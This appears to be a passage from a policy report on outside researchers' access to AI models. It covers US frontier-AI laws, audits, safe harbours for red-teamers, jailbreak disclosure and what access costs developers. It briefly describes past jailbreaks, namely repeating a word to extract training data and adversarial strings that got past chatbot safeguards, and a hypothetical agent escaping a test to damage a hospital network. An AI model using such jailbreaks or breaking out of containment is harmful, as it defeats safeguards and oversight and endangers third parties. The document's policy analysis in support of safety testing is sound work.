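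### American law: reports, audits and officials

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed more. None of them gives a tool builder a right to a model's outputs.

| Law or proposal | What everyone can read | Who can see unpublished material |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | State officials, in part |
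| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | State officials, in part |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and, from 2028, audit reports | Auditors hired by the developer |
| Federal proposals, not yet law | Varies | Federal officials |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. If the state funds CalCompute, a university lab could use it to run open models and train detectors or monitors, but the lab still wouldn't get samples from a closed model.

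New York's law closely follows California's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners wanted mandatory audits in both laws, but neither final version included them.

They did survive in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The law sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, a developer must give its auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, but may impose security and confidentiality conditions.

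The auditors check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so they have little to check if the framework promises little. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that these frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. An audit would therefore not cover a deepfake detector, but it would cover a monitor if the framework promises monitoring, since the auditor would want to know whether the monitor works.

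The developer also chooses and hires its auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want audits of the leading companies to rely less on the companies' own statements. Illinois has about a year left to find out whether enough people can do this work.

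According to MultiState, only the state's attorney general can enforce each of the three state laws, so an outside researcher can't sue a developer for breaking them.

In Congress, the main proposals as of early December 2026 are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These strong powers would go to officials, so a detector maker would benefit only if the regulator chose to share samples of model outputs.

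### Researchers nobody invited

Many useful tests come from people who never applied for special access. They open an ordinary account, try to get bad outputs from the model and publish what they find. This often breaks the terms of use. In the winter of 2023 to 2024, the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney closed Southen's account, then two more that Southen opened to continue the work.

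In March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow a disclosure policy (a legal safe harbour), and to protect them from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Longpre and colleagues noted that several companies already protected people who reported security holes, but that Anthropic and Meta kept the final say over who had acted in good faith, which may not reassure researchers whose findings would embarrass the company.

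A developer would object that anyone it catches misusing a model can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet people in advance, which would also stop companies from favouring friendly researchers. For people who don't seek vetting, the company could judge their conduct afterwards and allow an appeal. Someone who finds a jailbreak, reports it and stops behaves quite differently from someone who uses it to produce 500 phishing emails. The evidence that bans stop useful work was mostly individual cases like Southen's, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

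Two American laws add to researchers' worries. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, but a company can still sue them. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, which include software.

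In 2024, researchers asked the US Copyright Office to exempt people who test AI models for bias and similar problems from Section 1201, which bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works. The Office refused that October. It reasoned that an exemption wouldn't remove the obstacles the researchers described, such as account bans and usage limits, because these came from the companies' control over their own services. The refusal was a limited setback. If ordinary prompting doesn't bypass a lock, many red-teamers never needed the exemption, though some still can't be sure whether a particular jailbreak does. A promise from the developer, unlike the exemption, would also protect them from bans.

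Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In 2023, a group found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as they would have with a software flaw. But AI flaws often affect several companies at once. The same year, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of odd characters that got around the safeguards of open models and, with varying success, those of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Someone who found such a flaw had to contact each company separately, and some companies had no obvious address for reporting problems other than security holes.

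*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form that records the model version and how to reproduce the problem, disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes and protect the people who report problems, and a shared centre that passes each report to every company affected. Like CERT/CC, such a centre could also warn some defenders early, so that monitor builders could test their products against a new jailbreak before it became widely known.

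Companies have since taken partial steps. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run bounties for jailbreaks that defeat their protections against biological misuse. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that worked on GPT-5, but only to approved applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Such an agreement suits a company that wants to fix a weakness, but it prevents the tester from warning anyone else. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

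The promise in the EU Code is probably the most important so far, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the Code and a regulator is monitoring compliance. But the promise appears to protect only evaluators whom a company has accepted. Someone like Southen, with an ordinary account, would still depend on the company's goodwill.

### What each right costs a developer

A right to receive access requires a developer to act, and most of the cost is staff time rather than computing. For example, an evaluator might need 40,000 harmless traces of 10,000 tokens each to measure a monitor's false alarms. Those 400 million tokens would cost $50,000 even at the $125 per million that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview. Serving twenty such evaluators would cost $1 million at that price, and less at Anthropic's own cost of running the model. If the developer provides raw traces, it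 also has to limit the risk of copying, which could matter more than the cost of staff or computing.

A right not to be punished burdens the developer much less than a right of access. The developer has to write a policy, hear appeals and put up with some bad publicity. It also loses the ability to ban people on suspicion alone, which is useful when copiers are hiding among thousands of accounts. A good policy would therefore let the developer pause an account quickly, provided that it gave a reason and someone reviewed the case within days.

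Safe harbours can also protect testers too much. Brundage and colleagues want them to depend on following best practice and to avoid a "liability gap". If a tester lets an agent break out of a badly built test and damage a hospital's network, a promise from the developer shouldn't stop the hospital from suing. The third-party cyber evaluations that went wrong in August 2026 show that this is plausible.

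A red-teamer who works through ordinary prompts needs little more than protection from bans. After a model launches, a detector maker can get by with that protection and permission to train on the samples it buys. A monitor builder gains little from either, because the reasoning it needs to read would still be encrypted.
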